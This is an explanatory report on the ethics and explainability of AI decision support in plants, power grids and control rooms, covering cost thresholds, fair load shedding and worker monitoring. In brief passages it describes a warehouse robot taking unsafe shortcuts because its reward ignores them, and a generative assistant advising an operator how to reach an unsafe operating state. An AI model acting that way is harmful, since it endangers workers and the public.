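# Ethics and explainability of AI decision support in industry and critical infrastructure

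## How AI systems advise and act in plants, grids and control rooms

AI decision support in industry is software that learns from recorded data to advise the people who run chemical plants, power grids, pipelines, water works and railways. It gives them a prediction, a ranking or a recommendation, and they decide whether to act on it. In fewer installations, the software also operates the equipment. Mistakes have physical consequences, often for people who never chose to rely on the software. This makes the usual ethical questions about AI concrete, such as which risks a company may take to save money, what a person needs to know before following advice, and who is responsible for the result. The answers depend on how people ran these processes before learned models were introduced and on what the models do now.

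### Sensors, controllers and the people who watch them

Consider a distillation column, the tall vessel in which a chemical plant separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Sensors on the column measure temperature, pressure, flow and liquid level. A controller, a small dedicated computer, compares each measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and moves a valve to narrow the gap. The standard method is PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. If $e(t)$ is the gap at time $t$, the controller's output is

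$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(s)\,ds + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

The valve responds to the current gap between the measured value and its target, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. An engineer sets a constant for each of these three terms and can later trace any movement of the valve to the terms that produced it.

Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, acknowledges that PID control works poorly when several outside disturbances occur at once or when targets change often. Many plants therefore add advanced process control, a mathematical model that predicts how the process will respond and sends new setpoints to the PID loops in real time. Where this also fails, an experienced person sets the valves by hand.

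That person is the operator, who supervises the process from a control room and can act on it. The owner is the company that owns the plant. Screens in the control room display the measurements, and alarms call attention to values outside their limits. Operational technology is all the hardware and software that monitors and controls a physical process.

The Australian Energy Market Operator, which runs the grid of eastern and southern Australia, has two control rooms, with two operators on shift in each at all times. Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026), in *Australian Research in Power Systems Transformation Topic 3*, recorded operators there with eye-tracking glasses during training. Each desk had seven screens. The scenarios involved 28 applications with little integration between them, and operators used ten to twelve heavily. One operator spent two and a half minutes investigating an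 alarm, and began by moving from the alarm list to a network diagram, the market display and the telemetry system. An AI tool added as another separate application would compete with the existing ones for operators' attention.

An independent safety system backs up the controllers and the operator. Its separate protective equipment brings the process to a safe state whatever the main control system does, for example by shutting the plant down in an emergency or responding to fire and gas. Interlocks are simpler and block an action, such as starting a machine, unless certain conditions hold. Power grids use a similar protection called a remedial action scheme, which detects an abnormal state after a line or generator trips and, without an operator's approval, cuts off some customers or reduces generation to keep the grid stable. Equipment that follows fixed rules has long acted without human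 approval in these industries, so autonomy by itself is not new.

### What changes when a model learns from data

Engineers wrote the PID formula and the equations of advanced process control, whereas the behaviour of a data-driven model comes from recorded data. Its developers choose the inputs and a measure of error, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, sometimes millions of them, until the outputs fit the data. Such a model can capture relations that nobody had formulated, but most of its internal numbers have no meaning that an engineer could look up, and its behaviour is hard to predict under conditions absent from the records.

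Reinforcement learning is the type of machine learning that matters most for control. A program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more over time. An untrained program is not allowed to experiment with the valves of a live plant, so it trains in a simulator. PTQ's *REFINING INDIA 2025* (2025) describes one such process, in which the customer supplies two years of process history, a deep-learning system builds a simulator from it, the control program trains against that simulator, and engineers install the finished model on site. Any error in the simulator can pass into the controller. The reward also reflects human choices. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed Yokogawa's algorithm jointly with the company, calls the design of the reward the key to the method.

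Industrial data contain few examples of the events of most interest, because owners maintain their machines to prevent failures. Casey, in *Novity enters strategic partnership with Chiyoda Corp*, reports the view of two suppliers that conventional maintenance tools flag anomalies without predicting when the failure will come, and that purely data-driven tools need many records of machines run until they broke. The suppliers combine machine learning with physical equations and claim an accuracy above 90%. For rare events, accuracy alone means little. If 2% of machines fail in a given period, a program that always predicted "no failure" would be right 98% of the time.

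Equipment also changes after the training data end, as parts wear, crews replace them and sensors drift. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) reports these problems in heating, ventilation and lighting. Many sensors failed silently, and calibration shifted over time. Reinforcement-learning controllers looked promising in simulation, but the gap between simulation and a real university building was larger than expected. A building's thermal mass gives operators time to react. A gas plant may allow less time, though its instruments are probably better maintained.

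### From information to closed-loop control

Industrial software can take over more or less of a decision, and the levels of automation are easiest to tell apart by what the operator still has to do.

At the information step, the software displays the state of the process and the operator does the rest. Much of grid operation still works this way. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) described highly trained engineers who explore remedies mostly by hand in a simulation tool and rely mainly on experience. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) described much the same practice.

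Prediction adds an estimate of what will happen, such as the remaining useful life of a pump. An operator who receives only that estimate must work out what to do about it. The product that Casey describes starts from such estimates, but its two suppliers also promise a diagnosis and recommended actions, which would take it a step beyond prediction. They have so far signed a memorandum of understanding, and a roadmap from proof of concept to commercial deployment is still to come.

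Some AI systems recommend possible actions to operators. GridOptions helps operators at the transmission grid company TenneT manage congestion, which occurs when a power line nears its capacity. The tool searches for a varied set of remedies that perform well on several objectives, and it presents evidence for and against each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, one of whom works at TenneT, call it the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster point out in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support* that such tools supply context and recommendations without true collaboration between operator and software.

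With action on approval, the software prepares a complete action and carries it out once a person agrees. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) describes a research prototype that comes close to this. Its developers had trained a program to run a simulated grid alone, then adapted it to advise an operator. When a line is about to exceed its thermal limit, the program searches for sequences of switching actions that would relieve it and presents them in under three seconds. The operator makes the final decision, which the developers justify on grounds of human control and accountability. The learned core is the same in both roles, so whether it advises or acts depends on how engineers connect it, and a later owner could connect it differently. Whether the approval is a real check depends on the conditions of human oversight.

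In closed-loop control, the model's output takes effect without a person approving it. Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes two forms, which differ considerably in risk. In one, the model enters setpoints and existing PID or advanced controllers adjust the valve to meet them, so a well-understood device stands between the model and the valve. In the other, the model sets the valve position itself. Suppliers, including Yokogawa in *From Automation to Autonomy* (2026), also speak of a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. These terms usually mean, respectively, that a person approves each decision, supervises and can step in, or does neither.

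### The chemical plant that runs on reinforcement learning

The best-documented case of the direct form is a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant that belonged to JSR and later to ENEOS Materials. The column separates two substances with similar boiling points. Operators had set its valves by hand, because rain and snow upset the temperatures too quickly for conventional control. Controlling the column also meant balancing conflicting aims, keeping the liquid level and product quality right while using as much waste heat as possible.

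Yokogawa and JSR introduced AI control to a live plant in stages. They built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the algorithm, called FKDPP, on it. They then compared the resulting model with past operating data, including its behaviour in situations where problems had occurred. Next, they fed it live data and checked, among other things, whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. Finally, they let it control the column, with the existing interlocks in place and a planned response to an AI malfunction. It ran for 35 days in January and February 2022. The companies report that the products met their specifications and that operators "basically" only had to monitor.

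The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that operation stayed stable through outside temperature changes of about 40°C, and that the system used 40% less steam to hold the liquid level than manual control did. The same model stayed in use after modifications to the plant during the shutdown, which is some evidence against the worry about changing equipment, though it comes from a single column.

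A larger installation followed in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several coordinated FKDPP programs now control acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant, after a three-phase introduction. In initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine (the solvent that absorbs the acid gases) and steam and about 5% less electricity, and it needed far fewer manual interventions. The detailed evaluation was still under way at the time. The technique came closer to being a standard product a year later, when Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of the company's main control system with AI functions as standard, on sale from 19 November 2026.

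ENEOS Materials is therefore past the trial stage, and Fadhili has commissioned its system but was still measuring the benefits. Yokogawa offers the function in a standard product, which shows that it expects buyers but not how many plants have switched the function on. All the performance figures come from the seller and its customers, who have an interest in reporting good results. Yokogawa (2022) lists "explainable operation" among the algorithm's benefits but does not describe what explanation an operator receives.

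ABB's latest control system keeps AI-based decision support in a digital environment separate from the critical control layer, according to Automation World's *ABB Launches Automation Extended to Modernize Legacy DCS*. A faulty model in this arrangement can still mislead an operator, but it cannot directly control a valve.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, have a much more limited record in control rooms than numerical optimisers such as GridOptions and FKDPP, which do not depend on them. An early assessment in the proceedings of *2023 The International Congress on Sustainability Science & Engineering (ICOSSE)* (2023) was that generative AI is far less suited to process control than reinforcement learning, but it predates today's models. Language models would be better suited to searching procedures or summarising alarms. These tasks belong to the information step, where a person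 reads any incorrect output before it can affect the process.

The closest evidence on AI acting directly comes from factory robots. Some newer robot models take a typed instruction and camera images and produce motor commands. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) assessed 324 broadly trained robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best met only a fraction of them. The models are still far from ready for industrial use, though the exact scores deserve some caution because the procedure was deliberately conservative and a language model did much of the judging.

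### A compressor on a gas pipeline

From here on, this report uses an invented example with illustrative numbers. A compressor on a gas pipeline raises the pressure to keep the gas flowing. A data-driven model reads the machine's vibration, the temperature of its bearings and the pressure at the seals that keep gas inside the casing. One evening the model estimates a 9% chance of failure within 72 hours, up from the usual 2%. A planned stop costs 200,000 euros and prevents the failure, which would cost 2 million euros. The system provides decision support, so the operator decides whether to stop the compressor.

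On these figures, the expected loss from running on is 0.09 × 2,000,000 = 180,000 euros, slightly less than the cost of the stop. The two are equal at a failure probability of 10%, so a modest model error, such as an estimate of 11% instead of 9%, would reverse the decision. The calculation also leaves out the value of human life. The operator will learn little from experience, because if the 9% is accurate, 91 of every 100 such warnings would pass without a failure even if nobody acted, and after a planned stop nobody finds out whether a failure would have followed.

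The operator has to decide during the shift whether to stop the compressor, and will have to answer questions about the decision afterwards. A maintenance engineer who opens the machine wants to know where to look, and a percentage doesn't show that. The owner pays whether the compressor is stopped or fails, and also supplied the cost figures. The model's supplier knows how it works and may regard that as a trade secret. The regulator has to judge the arrangement from documents, usually long before or long after the decision. People living near the compressor station would be exposed to any escaping gas but have no say in the decision. Customers further down the line could lose their supply if the compressor fails, or for a shorter time if it is stopped unnecessarily.

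## Which ethical choices are built into an industrial decision system

Whether the gas compressor should stop depends on the owner's cost figures as well as the model's estimate. Many engineers would still call the advice neutral because it is calculated from these numbers. In *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, Tan and Hoffmann (2026), who both work for the automation company ABB, report that industrial companies have likewise mostly avoided the word "ethics" for their own AI development. One likely reason is that people in industry see ethics as working against business goals. Another is that the companies may not have noticed that the work raised ethical questions.

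The claim that an industrial decision system is neutral rests on three premises, each of which overlooks decisions that can change what the system advises. The premises are that the company has already fixed the objective, that the costs are facts, and that only efficiency is at stake. Each is partly true, since the programmer of a failure-prediction model did not choose the company's business, repair bills are real, and wasted gas benefits nobody.

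### From a company's aim to a number

Companies rarely state their aims in a form that a computer can optimise. An owner may want few breakdowns and few needless stops, and someone then has to decide how many needless stops are worth one breakdown. Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains*, discuss this choice through two measures. Precision ($P$) is the share of alarms that turn out to be right, and recall ($R$) is the share of real events that the model catches. In their example, a manufacturer predicts late deliveries. A false alarm makes it hold extra stock, while a missed delay may disrupt production and cost more. They suggest combining the two measures in a weighted score, the F-measure, whose standard form is

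$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A $\beta$ above 1 favours recall and a $\beta$ below 1 favours precision. The value of $\beta$ expresses how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other, so the right value can't be found in the data. Setting the compressor's alarm level involves the same choice. Lowering it from 10% to 8% would catch at least as many failures but would usually cause more unnecessary stops.

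Developers can also make this choice during training, where the operator won't see it. Because failures are rare, developers may multiply the penalty for each one the model misses, a technique called cost-sensitive learning. This can raise the model's outputs, so that a displayed 9% no longer means nine failures in a hundred such cases. An operator who compares that figure with a threshold based on costs would then count the cost of failure twice.

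Developers sometimes choose a measure that poorly represents their aim. Brintrup and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that is rewarded for each item it moves. This works well in a simulator with a fixed layout, but in a real warehouse with people walking about, the robot may take unsafe shortcuts because the reward does not penalize them. In Tan and Hoffmann's example, the bad objective comes from the operator. A plant operator could ask a generative AI assistant how to reach a more profitable but unsafe operating state, and the assistant might answer from its general knowledge of similar processes, even though no approved procedure contains such instructions.

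The records can introduce a judgement too. In another of Brintrup and colleagues' cases, a company asked workers to enter the cause of each production delay. They almost never chose "operator error", and they often chose "random stoppage" because it was quick. At a different company, goods that arrived on Friday often entered the system only on Monday, because fewer warehouse staff worked on Fridays. A model trained on those dates would have rated punctual suppliers as late when the company's own staffing had caused the delay.

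### The price of a death at the compressor

The compressor's break-even point follows from a general rule. If $C_s$ is the cost of a planned stop and $C_f$ the cost of a failure, stopping is cheaper on average when the failure probability $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{C_s}{C_f}$$

In millions of euros, the threshold is 0.2/2 = 10%, so at 9% the machine runs.

The 2 million euro cost of a failure does not include harm to people. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a failure kills someone, and that the owner values a death at 10 million euros. The expected cost of a failure then rises by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 million euros, to 2.5 million. The threshold falls to 0.2/2.5 = 8%, so the advice is now to stop the machine. This change comes from a value judgement, since the model and its estimate are the same as before.

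The 5% is a factual estimate, but a weak one, because few compressors fail and fewer still kill anyone. The 10 million euro figure also involves an ethical choice. Economists can study what people pay to reduce small risks to their lives, which is useful evidence about preferences, but it doesn't settle whether a company should apply the result to other people. Nor does it settle whether the company should use the same figure for a technician who accepts some risk as part of a paid job and a neighbour who never agreed to any.

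An owner who dislikes putting a price on life may leave the entry blank, but the calculation then treats the price as zero. Running the machine at a 9% risk makes sense only if a death is valued at less than about 4.4 million euros. If the value were above 160 million euros, the threshold would drop below 2%, which is the compressor's ordinary risk over 72 hours, and the owner could never justify running it. Anyone who operates such a machine is therefore using some finite value, even if it is never written down.

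Deaths are the most serious possible omission, but there are others. The owner may count its own lost revenue but not the losses of customers whose gas supply fails. It also chooses whether to count energy use. Tan and Hoffmann propose that an AI model should save more energy over its lifetime than its training and operation consume, and they propose a similar test for money. The two tests can give different results, for instance where energy is cheap and the model mainly saves labour, and the company then has to decide which one counts.

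### Who goes without power

An objective can include every cost and still ignore who bears it. This is clearest in load shedding, when a power shortage forces the grid operator to disconnect some customers to keep the rest of the grid running.

Suppose three feeders, the lines that carry power to separate districts, each draw 60 MW, and one of them must be off at any given time over a three-hour period. An outage costs customers 9,000 euros per MWh on feeder A, 7,000 on B and 3,000 on C. Feeder C serves poor households with electric heating, which could be why its cost figure is low if the analyst measured lost business output or what customers would pay to avoid an outage.

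Always cutting C costs 60 × 3 × 3,000 = 540,000 euros, while rotating hourly costs 60 × (9,000 + 7,000 + 3,000) = 1,140,000 euros. A planner told to minimise total cost would cut C, and most grid software works this way by default. *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (De Carvalho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that optimisation is utilitarian unless someone changes it, in that it maximises the total without regard to its distribution. *Fairly Extreme* (Sundar, Deka and Bent, 2023) reports that operators routinely minimise total lost load, which can place most of an outage on a few customers.

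Equal shares are the most common alternative in the studies that de Carvalho and colleagues reviewed. Another is to give priority to the worst off, a principle associated with the philosopher John Rawls. In this example, "worst off" could mean at least three things. If the planner minimises the largest energy loss on any feeder, the outage rotates hourly, because the feeders are the same size. If the planner minimises the largest loss in euros, each feeder loses about 306,000 euros and C is still off for longest. If the worst off are the people who were poorest and coldest before the outage, the planner spares C and cuts B.

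The table compares these plans. Its last column gives Jain's index, one of the fairness measures that Sundar and colleagues use. With three feeders, the index is 1 when all lose the same amount of energy and 0.33 when one bears the entire loss.

| Plan | Minutes off (A / B / C) | Total outage cost | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cut the cheapest | 0 / 0 / 180 | 540,000 euros | 0.33 |
| Rotate hourly | 60 / 60 / 60 | 1,140,000 euros | 1.00 |
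| Keep the largest loss in euros as small as possible | 34 / 44 / 102 | about 919,000 euros | 0.80 |
| Spare the poorest district, cut the cheaper of the others | 0 / 180 / 0 | 1,260,000 euros | 0.33 |

The index measures how uneven the losses are and contains no information about who suffers them. It gives the same score to cutting only the poorest district as to sparing it entirely, so it can't replace a judgement about need.

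The price of fairness also depends on how losses are measured. Sundar and colleagues define it as the relative increase in total lost load compared with the most efficient plan. Every plan in the table sheds 180 MWh, so by their definition the price of fairness here is zero. Measured in outage costs, the price of rotation is 600,000/540,000, or 111%.

Instead of changing what the software minimises, a planner can require a minimum level of fairness. If $d$ lists the energy that each of $n$ customers loses, Sundar and colleagues add the condition

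$$(1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\sqrt{n})\,\|d\|_2 \le \|d\|_1$$

where $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the losses and $\|d\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. At $\varepsilon = 0$ any distribution is allowed, and at $\varepsilon = 1$ all losses must be equal. They show that a stricter requirement never lowers the total lost load, and that a damaged network may be unable to meet the strictest ones. A planner can use this to see what each degree of equality would cost. The choice of $\varepsilon$ remains open, and de Carvalho and colleagues criticise the measure for giving no guidance on it.

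A calculation for the Pakistani distribution company Lesco suggests that the trade-off may be milder in practice than in the three-feeder example. In *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018), hourly rotation among zones cost 465,640 units, 29% more than the cheapest plan at 360,210. The gap depends on how much outage costs differ between zones, and in the three-feeder example they differ by a factor of three.

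Power cuts that are fair between districts can still be unfair to households within them. Most methods cut power at a bus, a point in the network that supplies many homes, and *Fairly Wired* (2025) argues that this is often unfair to individual households. Smart switches could divide power more finely, but someone would still have to justify the rule for dividing it. *Fair Allocation Based Soft Load Shedding* (2020) points out that equal shares give some homes more electricity than they want and others too little. A max-min rule avoids this waste by first giving every home as much as the smallest user needs, then sharing out the remainder in the same way. This favours homes with low demand, which may be poor households saving money or rich ones away on holiday.

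The same conflict arises when planners assign repair crews after a storm. *Restoring Power Fairly* (2026) warns that efficient plans may send crews to the largest loads and leave small or isolated communities waiting much longer. It distinguishes horizontal fairness, which concerns how service is spread across communities, from vertical fairness, which gives more weight to communities that an outage would hurt more. A planner who wants vertical fairness needs data on vulnerability and must decide which kinds count.

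### Who lost power in Texas

In February 2021, a winter storm and a shortage of generation left more than 4.5 million customers in Texas without power, many of them for days. Electricity companies cut off customers to keep the whole grid from collapsing. *The inequitable distribution of power interruptions during the 2021 Texas winter storm* (Shah et al., 2023) used satellite images of night-time lighting to estimate who lost power. The study compared the storm nights with the previous year, corrected for cloud and snow, and matched the darkened areas with census data for neighbourhoods that usually have fewer than 2,000 people.

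About 33% of people lost power in the areas with the highest share of minority residents, compared with 18% to 19% in predominantly white areas. An earlier estimate reported in the National Center for Disaster Preparedness' *Disaster Response and Equity* showed a much wider gap, 47% compared with 10% to 11%. The later figures deserve more confidence because Shah's team checked their method against independent data. Its results closely matched the utility's counts in Austin, but in Houston it missed about a quarter of the areas where sensors had recorded an outage.

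More surprisingly, the share of people without power was 22% to 24% at every income level, and in the statistical model the wealthier minority areas were the most likely to lose power. Local reporting in *Utility data reveals uneven toll of Texas blackouts* (Skibell and Lee, 2021) had suggested a simpler division between rich and poor, with a brightly lit downtown Austin next to a dark East Austin. Both observations can be true, since conditions in one city's centre can differ from those across the state. But a fairness rule based only on income would probably have missed most of the disparity that Shah found.

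The evidence shows an unequal outcome but not that anyone intended it, and the cause remains unclear. Texas law gives priority to areas with hospitals, fire stations and similar facilities, but having them reduced an area's chance of an outage by only about 16%, too little to explain the difference. Minority residents were concentrated in the counties with more outages, and the team saw no clear pattern within Harris County, the most populous. Satellite images cannot distinguish deliberate cuts from storm damage.

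Human decisions contributed even to the shortage itself. *Community-scale Big Data Reveals Disparate Impacts of the Texas Winter Storm* (2021) notes that the state's power plants had not been prepared for such cold. A load-shedding model that works out the best response to a given shortage treats that earlier spending decision as fixed. If its developers train it on records of past cuts, it may also learn to repeat the pattern of those cuts.

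### Watching the people who watch the process

Operators and other workers are a source of data. Goodwin and colleagues made eye-tracking recordings of grid operators in training, which an employer could use to redesign seven crowded screens or to rank the operators by speed.

There is a good case for measuring workers' strain. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, criticise production planning for treating workers as standard resources with a fixed rate of output. Software that schedules work on this assumption gives the same load to a rested person and an exhausted one. Wearable sensors can record heart rhythm, skin conductance and muscle activity, while cameras can estimate posture and the strain on joints. One deployment they describe used sensors on 43 manufacturing workers to predict physical fatigue continuously. Elsewhere, engineers analysed video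 and moved high-risk tasks to robots, which reduced ergonomic stress by 13%, although they had filmed only one worker.

In the same survey, the fatigue models did considerably worse on demographic groups absent from their training data, so the protection may be weakest for workers unlike the volunteers who supplied that data. The survey also reports that mental workload is even harder to measure and that no method is reliable across different workplaces. A fatigue alarm with a low threshold sends alert people home, which may cost them pay, while a high threshold leaves tired people at the controls.

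Brintrup and colleagues recount reports that Amazon warehouse workers carried scanners that alerted a manager after 18 minutes of "idle time" in a shift, and that trips to the toilet and to fetch water counted as idle. Data collected to protect workers can also be used for other purposes. In another of their cases, a factory introduced a camera system during the pandemic to check distancing and protective equipment. The company later combined the system's data with personal records to estimate which workers might form a union, and moved some of them to other shifts.

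Asking workers for consent is the usual response to concerns about monitoring, but consent has moral force only if a worker can refuse without being penalised. An employee who declines to wear a heart-rate sensor may reasonably fear losing a promotion, even if the form says participation is voluntary. Guillen and Teodoro (2022), writing on trustworthy AI in manufacturing, follow the European Commission's expert group in treating workers as vulnerable because employers have more power and information. They also warn of "chilling effects", in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is watching.

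In a control room, this effect reduces safety. If the compressor's owner recorded how often each operator rejects the model's advice and used the count in annual reviews, operators would learn to accept advice they doubt. The owner would then lose the independent judgement it employs them for.

Consent alone also cannot decide whether monitoring is justified, because an operator's refusal isn't a purely private matter if their exhaustion could endanger a town. The employer then has to show that the monitoring works, that it is necessary, and that shorter shifts or more staff would not achieve the same result. Restrictions on how the data is used matter more here than signed consent. The employer can process body signals on the device and delete them, keep them out of disciplinary files, and negotiate the terms with workers as a group, who can refuse more safely than individuals. Pereira and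 colleagues want field trials to test whether consultation before installation and a power to override each decision protect workers' autonomy. They found no validated industrial system that connects live sensing, work scheduling and worker feedback.

The scale of AI monitoring seems to matter, because a stored record of every yawn can be searched years later by someone with a different purpose, while a foreman who notices a yawn forgets it by the evening. Some managers will argue that supervisors have always watched workers and that AI only adds scale and accuracy. Brintrup and colleagues list this as an open question.

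### Whether regulators have already settled the values

Engineers can object that the designer of a model makes none of these choices. Safety regulators set limits, and a long-established rule in safety engineering requires owners to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which usually means adding protection until its cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. On this view, society made the value judgement when it adopted the rule, and the engineer applies it.

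Much of this is right. Under such a rule, the owner of the compressor could not defend a calculation that left out deaths. It is also better for an operator on a night shift to use a threshold that others have already debated than to work out the value of a life on the spot.

The advice can still vary under this rule. Suppose the model's estimate were 7%. If one owner values a death at 10 million euros, the threshold is 8% and the compressor runs. If another interprets "grossly disproportionate" to mean that the owner must spend up to three times the value of the harm avoided, the 10 million become 30 million. The expected cost of a failure is then 2 + 0.05 × 30 = 3.5 million euros, the threshold is 0.2/3.5 = 5.7%, and the compressor stops. Both owners can say that they followed the rule, because its wording does not fix the multiplier. A regulator should publish a multiplier where it can,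 but choosing one would be a further value judgement, made in public.

The rule also deals more with how large a risk is than with who bears it. It offers little help in choosing between rotating an outage among districts and cutting power to the district where an outage costs least, when both plans keep the grid stable. The Texan priority for critical facilities settled part of that question, but not the order in which everyone else would lose power. The rule does not cover what an employer may do with an operator's heart rate data once the shift has ended safely.

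### What the reviews leave unresolved

Vermesan, De Luca and colleagues, in *Ethical Considerations and Trustworthy Industrial AI Systems*, call the ethics of industrial AI a new field with no established set of issues. They note that components that each meet an ethical standard may not meet it together, which is a particular problem for large installations. For example, two compressor stations could each follow a defensible shutdown threshold, stop on the same evening, and leave the same town without gas. Neither station's model would contain the error, so someone has to examine the combined system again whenever it changes, as well as at the start.

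Brintrup and colleagues end with 38 research questions. In several about workers, they ask what counts as personal data in a factory, whether workers can decline its use, how to limit data to the purpose for which the company collected them, and how people without technical training could check a model for bias. They also ask how the choice of performance measure affects outcomes in different settings. For power networks, de Carvalho and colleagues find that studies lack shared definitions of fairness and seldom report the trade-offs of making a network fairer, which makes the studies' proposals hard to compare. Guillen and Teodoro call for research to turn four general principles (human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability) into requirements for particular technologies, such as collaborative robots.

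These agendas are better at listing values than at ranking them. Fatigue monitoring may both prevent harm and reduce autonomy, and an employer instructed to respect both values still wouldn't know whether to install it. The load-shedding studies are more useful here because they at least calculate how much of one aim a planner gives up for another.

It also matters who does the ranking. Tan and Hoffmann define industrial AI ethics as "the understanding of the industrial sector of what is right and wrong", within the limits of law and of the morality of developers and users. They acknowledge that companies wrote their ethics guidelines partly to build trust and partly to avert regulation, and they name "ethics-washing" as a risk. Their definition mentions developers and users but not the people who live beside the plant, so a company could fully satisfy it without asking those people whether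 the compressor's threshold should be 8% or 10%.

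## What counts as an explanation, and for whom

When the compressor's estimated risk rises from 2% to 9%, the operator and the maintenance engineer will want to know why, and so will the neighbours if gas later escapes. They need different explanations, so a purchase contract that only requires the system to be "explainable" lets the supplier choose whom to satisfy. According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, most explanations suit technical experts and give operators limited insight.

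### Five terms that are easy to confuse

Transparency means the people concerned receive relevant information about a system, such as its data sources, limits and design. Interpretability is a property of the model itself, and means a person can follow how it turns inputs into an output. An explanation gives a particular audience the reasons for an output in a form they can understand. A justification gives good grounds for acting on the output, whether or not the model used them. For example, an inspection report that found a worn bearing would justify following a model's advice to stop a compressor, even if the model never received the report. Traceability means someone can later follow an output back to the data, model version and human decisions behind it.

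These meanings are close to those in *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), an international technical specification from ISO/IEC. It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, so a system can be explainable to one group and not to another. A draft that ISO/IEC circulated in March 2025 also distinguishes a decision's rationale, meaning the reasons that affected it, from a justification, meaning reasons that would be sufficient for the decision whether or not they affected it.

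Other writers use the terms differently. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft transparency standard from the engineers' association IEEE that limits explainability to what non-experts can access. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, call any explanation of a particular decision a justification. Two companies could sign a contract that uses these terms and later disagree about what they had agreed to.

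### Where the terms come apart

A model can be completely open and still be impossible to understand. Suppose a linear model calculates a risk score $s$ for the compressor from 500 sensors:

$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{500}x_{500}$$

The owner can publish every weight, but the weights can mislead. Suppose the first two sensors are thermometers on the same bearing that nearly always agree. Weights of 0.3 and 0.3 then give almost the same score as weights of 5.3 and −4.7, because both pairs add up to 0.6, and the training data can hardly distinguish them. An engineer who saw the second pair might conclude that a hotter bearing lowers the risk. With hundreds of correlated sensors, most of the weights could mislead in this way. The model also lacks what the ISO/IEC draft calls simulatability, because a person could not apply its criteria mentally and obtain the output. Sheh and Monteath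 similarly argue that printing all of a neural network's weights technically reveals how it reached its decision, but that nobody could use the printout for any realistic problem.

A rule can also be easy to understand without being justified. Suppose the compressor has a fixed rule to shut down when the bearing temperature exceeds 95°C, and nobody recorded why. "The temperature reached 96°C" fully explains a shutdown, and any operator can predict the next one. Yet the bearing's maker may have set the limit for a lubricant that the owner no longer uses, or an engineer may have guessed it. Sheh and Monteath distinguish explanations of how a model used its inputs from explanations of how the model came about, and find that researchers have largely neglected the second kind. The 95°C rule also lacks an explanation of how it came about, although no machine learning was involved. The owner should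 keep the limit until an engineer has worked out what it protects against.

An attribution can be correct and still not help the person who reads it. Suppose the screen correctly attributes most of the compressor's increased risk to vibration. The cause could be a worn bearing, a loose bolt or a faulty sensor, and each calls for a different response, so the operator still doesn't know whether to stop the machine, slow it down or send someone to look.

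Researchers in Norway reached a similar conclusion. *FAITH*, by the research institute SINTEF, describes the institute's pilot at Veas, the country's largest wastewater plant, where AI supports nitrogen removal. *Explanations for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure* (2025), a position paper by staff of both organisations, draws on AI development in wastewater treatment to discuss the benefit of targeting explanations, the need for explanations to lead users to act, and the implications of inaccurate ones. The paper reflects on a single ongoing project, and its abstract does not give the number of people consulted, so its lessons are best taken as informed judgement.

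### Who needs to know what, and how soon

The table sets out what each person at or near the compressor would need.

| Person | Main question | Time available | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Is the warning real, and what do I do next? | Seconds to minutes | The measurement that changed, the state of its sensor, the next step in the procedure |
| Maintenance engineer | Where do I look, and for what? | Hours | Trends for each sensor, similar past cases and the repairs that solved them |
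| Safety manager | When does the model go wrong? | Weeks, before approval | Test results, origin of the training data, known limits |
| Investigator | What did the screen show, and what did people do? | Months, after the event | A time-stamped log of inputs, outputs, model version and actions |
| Neighbours | What could happen to us, and who accepted that risk? | Before approval and after any accident | An account in plain language, with a person to contact |

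Interviews with industrial staff support parts of the first two rows. The rows for the safety manager and the investigator are close to the draft that Winfield and colleagues describe, which records a working group's judgement. The neighbours' row is inferred from what they stand to lose, because these researchers mainly consulted people inside the industries.

The time available depends on the situation as well as on the job. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment at which an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline:

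$$t_{\text{last}} = t_{\text{deadline}} - t_{\text{lead}}$$

Here $t_{\text{lead}}$ is the time the action needs. After an overload alarm on a power grid, operators have to act before heat expands the line so far that it disconnects automatically. Railway dispatchers may have only minutes after an accident, but a few hours to reroute trains around a temporary obstruction.

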